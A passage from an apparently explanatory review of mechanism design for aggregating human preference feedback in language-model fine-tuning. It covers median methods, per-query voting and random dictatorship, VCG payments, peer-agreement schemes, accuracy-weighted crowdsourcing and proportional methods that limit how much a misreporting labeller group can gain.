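or roughly $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$. The number $\kappa^*$ is like $\kappa_i$, but it measures only how well the pairs cover $\pi^*$, for the labeller whose pairs cover it worst. The same bound holds if labellers exaggerate without reversing any preference, since exaggeration only makes the sign of a value easier to detect.

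The term $k\sqrt{d/n}$ reflects errors in the estimates. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to compare a hundred times as many pairs to keep the term constant. The factor of $k$ may be larger than necessary, because the proof adds up all the labellers' errors, whereas a median never moves by more than the largest single error.

The term $\sqrt{d/k}$ is the loss from using the median instead of the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the method converges to the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But the proof in their preprint relies on the median and the mean always converging in large groups, which is false for lopsided distributions. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers value friendliness at −0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.9. The mean is 0.3 and the median is −0.1, so the method chooses the least friendly model however many labellers there are.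 Its average reward is −0.3, while the friendliest model's is 0.3. The claim therefore needs a further condition, such as values spread symmetrically round their mean.

The preprint contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how large the gains and losses would be on real data. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards and restricted sets of policies to future work.

### Voting on each query

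Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask how to combine them once people have reported them. They also assume linear rewards, but measure a model by its effect on people instead of by its parameters. Each *deployment query* $z$, a question the model faces in use, offers two possible answers. Let $\alpha_z$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)$. Its *impact vector* is

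$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)-\tfrac12\right)\right].$$

This vector lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin-flipping would. A person with values $\theta_i$ gains $\theta_i^{\top}\psi$ over coin-flipping, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone.

Suppose two queries are equally common, and the features are again thoroughness and friendliness. In one query, the first answer is more thorough by 1 and less friendly by 1. In the other, it is better by 1 on both. A model that always picks the first answer has an impact of (1/2, 0). A model that instead picks the second answer on the query with the trade-off has an impact of (0, 1/2). Someone who values the features at (1, 2) gains 1/2 from the first model and 1 from the second. The possible impacts form a diamond with corners at (±1/2, 0) and (0,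 ±1/2).

Under *voting by issues*, people in effect vote on each query separately. Their reported values determine which answer they vote for, and a rule turns the votes into the probability of each answer. An extra vote must never make an answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. Majority voting is one example. All such rules are strategy-proof, because a person's welfare is a sum over queries and a vote on one query can't change the answer to another. Lying about C to hurt A, which works on Borda scores, doesn't work here.

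These rules use only the direction of a person's preference, not its strength. Someone with values (10, 20) ranks all impacts in the same order as someone with values (1, 2). If claiming the larger values led to a better impact, the person with the smaller values would claim them too. A strategy-proof rule therefore can't reward people for the strength they report.

A rule that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes is a *random dictatorship*. It decides as if it drew a person at random for each query and followed that person's choice. Developers may give people different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on the reports. They don't need a separate model for each person, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the random draw, either exactly or as closely as the developers like. For example,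 if there is only one query and two-thirds of people prefer one answer, the model picks that answer two-thirds of the time.

Ignoring how strongly people prefer an option can lower total welfare. Suppose nine people each gain 0.1 if a model picks a over b, and a tenth person loses 1. Choosing b is better in total, but a random dictatorship picks a 90 per cent of the time. Its expected total welfare is −0.04 relative to coin-flipping, while always choosing b would give 0.05. The earlier guarantee of $1/k$ for following a random labeller doesn't apply here, because welfare measured relative to coin-flipping can be negative.

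Such extreme cases didn't arise in Wojtowicz and colleagues' tests on real choices. But in their dataset on chatbot answers, which covered 2,387 people, some people did worse than under coin-flipping whether developers used a random dictatorship, standard pooled training or the policy with the highest total welfare. Developers can set a minimum welfare for everyone, but this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it, so people may gain by overstating their losses. Labellers can manipulate a special case of this method, which maximises the reward of the worst-off person.

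### When standard training becomes a vote

In the exception described earlier, where the model chooses between pairs like those in its training data, pooled training works as a vote of this kind. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favour the first answer to query $z$. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\hat\theta)\right]=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\,\mu_z\right].$$

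Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_z[\alpha_z/2]$ from both sides shows that the model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by copying a randomly drawn label. If labellers choose without noise, every label is a vote, which is why the rule is strategy-proof. The rule is a random dictatorship if each labeller supplies the same share of the labels on every query.

With noisy labels, a labeller gains most by picking her preferred answer every time. Developers could therefore ask labellers to do that, and nobody would have a reason to do anything else. This wouldn't stop labellers from gaming the training of a chatbot that composes its own answers instead of choosing between two.

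### Why these rules can jump

Suppose two people disagree about which of two answers to a query is better, and a third casts the deciding vote under majority rule. If the third person's preference for the first answer, $\alpha_z^{\top}\theta$, changes from −0.001 to 0.001, the model switches from always giving the second answer to always giving the first. Majority rule is therefore discontinuous here, even though it is unanimous and strategy-proof. By contrast, when people want a result close to an ideal point in Euclidean space, every unanimous strategy-proof rule is continuous.

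The difference comes from which point of a menu people like best. With distance preferences, it is the point nearest to their ideal point, and on a convex menu the nearest point never moves further than the ideal point does. With a linear reward, the best point is always on the edge of the menu. Suppose someone can choose any level of friendliness from −1 to 1, so the menu has no gap. If the value she puts on friendliness changes from 0.001 to −0.001, her favourite level still jumps from 1 to −1.

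When a small change in one person's feedback makes a strategy-proof rule jump to a different outcome, her own reward hardly changes, because she is almost indifferent between the two outcomes. Other people may care a great deal about the change, so a rule she can't manipulate can still expose them to her small errors.

The shape of the menu also affects continuity. On a round menu, such as a disc centred on zero, the best point moves gradually as a person's values change direction, and jumps only if all the values pass through zero at once. With a limited number of queries, the set of possible impacts has flat sides and corners like the diamond, and a person's favourite impact jumps from corner to corner. If there are many queries with different mixtures of features, a small change in someone's values usually changes only a few of their votes, so the overall impact changes little, although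 the answer to a particular query can still flip. A random dictatorship with equal weights also limits the size of each flip, since one person among $k$ can change the probability of an answer by at most $1/k$.

### Charging for influence

Payments let developers maximise total welfare, taking into account how strongly people hold their preferences, and still make honesty the best policy. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a provider that sells fine-tuning to customers with different preferences. They show that if the provider simply maximises the customers' welfare, reporting preferences honestly is usually not a customer's best strategy. They therefore adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each customer for the loss their participation causes others.

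In its basic form, person $i$ pays

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{j\ne i}J_j(\pi)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i}J_j(\hat\pi),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the chosen policy and $J_j$ is person $j$'s reported reward from a policy. The maximum on the left doesn't depend on person $i$'s report. After paying, person $i$ is left with everyone's total reward minus this fixed amount, so she wants the provider to maximise the true total.

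In the earlier example with two labellers, labeller 1 gets 1/2 from answer a and 3/4 from answer b, while labeller 2 gets 1/2 from a and 0 from b. If both are honest, the provider chooses a and labeller 1 pays nothing. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike friendliness, the provider chooses b, but she has to pay the 1/2 that labeller 2 loses, so she ends up with 1/4 instead of 1/2.

The basic payment doesn't stop groups from misreporting together. Suppose two people would each gain 0.1 if b were chosen over a, while everyone else together would lose 1. If each of the two claims to gain 5, b wins. Neither pays anything, because b would have won with the other's claim alone.

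Sun and colleagues prove that their scheme remains approximately strategy-proof when the reported preferences contain errors, and support their results with experiments on real language models. But Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are "often impractical". The provider must express everyone's rewards in money, and hired labellers expect to receive wages, not make payments. The scheme best suits the setting Sun and colleagues describe, in which customers already pay for a shared model and can say what a better one is worth to them.

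### Paying for effort

Payments to labellers can also give them a reason to read the answers carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for eliciting honest opinions when nobody can check them against the truth. One is output agreement, which pays people when their judgements match someone else's. But labellers can all earn the money by always choosing the first answer without reading anything. Someone who prefers B but expects most others to prefer A also earns more by choosing A.

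*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, a 2025 proposal by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, models labellers who decide how much effort to make and whether to be honest. It defines three properties that a good scheme should have. Judging by its name, one of these, "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility", concerns cases where people answer without informing themselves. Manyika and colleagues propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but so far they only "hope to prove" that it can satisfy all three.

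### Rewarding accuracy with weight

Influence itself can serve as a reward. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study services such as navigation apps, which ask users whether a road is congested and later learn the answer from sensors. In each round $t$, worker $i$ reports a probability $\hat p$, and the service uses the weighted average of the reports to fine-tune its model. Once it knows the outcome $o$, which is 0 or 1, it updates the worker's weight:

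$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-a\,(\hat p-o)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is a small positive number. If there are several questions in a round, the service averages the squared errors.

A worker who believes that the chance of congestion is 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.3 if she reports 1, so she maximises her expected weight by reporting honestly. But under a common alternative formula, which multiplies the weight by $e^{-(\hat p-o)^2}$, the same worker can raise her expected weight for the next round from 0.824 to 0.831 times its current value by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7.

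Hao and Duan compare the service's total squared error with that of the most accurate worker. For $N$ workers and $T$ rounds, they prove that the difference is at most $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With ten workers, the bound is about 0.10 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100,000. The median has no such guarantee. If one worker always knows the answer and two others always report 0.5, the median has a squared error of 0.25 in every round.

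This advantage over the median exists only because the questions have correct answers. If labellers disagree about how friendly a chatbot should be, there is no outcome to check their answers against, so no worker is the most accurate. The proof also assumes that workers care about their weight, or a payment based on it, and not about what the model does. Someone who falsely reports congestion on her own street will be given a lower weight, but she may accept that if the app sends drivers elsewhere.

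### Limiting a group's gain

When a model chooses among many answers, pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to run a random dictatorship. Suppose half of the labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and nobody puts B first. If half instead rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but half of the labellers put B first.

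The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite is each answer. Let $u_y$ be the lowest share of comparisons that answer $y$ wins against any one rival. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ prefers it to all its rivals, so their share of the population, $w_y$, can't exceed $u_y$. The method gives $y$ with probability $u_y$ divided by the sum of the upper limits for all answers.

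The labellers whose favourite is $y$ can't raise $u_y$ by lying, because they already choose $y$ every time. They can lower the limits for other answers, but not below the true shares of the people who like those answers best. These shares add up to $1-w_y$. Whatever the group reports, the probability of $y$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{u_y}{u_y+1-w_y}\;\le\;\frac{1+w_y}{2}.$$

In the earlier Borda example, two labellers rank four answers A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. The method picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The third labeller can make B the Borda winner by moving A to the bottom, but doing so does not change these probabilities.

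Other misreports still work. Suppose 40 per cent of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another 30 per cent rank them B, A, C, and the rest rank them C, B, A. The largest group can help its favourite by pretending to prefer C to B:

| Largest group's report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A, B, C | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Misreport: A, C, B | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If C is worth nothing to the group's members, they gain from this when B is worth less than about 57 per cent of what A is worth to them. But the bound here is 40 per cent, so no misreport can raise A's probability beyond the group's true share. The method therefore limits how over-represented a group can become, but it does not remove the incentive to lie. It is also continuous, even near a tie, because the limits change gradually with the labels.

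*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tests this approach on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard training without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a group that misreported raised its favourite film's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average. Under a version of the proposed method that slightly favours better-supported films, the gain was 0.09 points. The most proportional version made less popular choices, which people preferred to a random film 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for standard training. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model with the method, but for that model they measured only popularity and proportionality, not how much a group could gain by misreporting.
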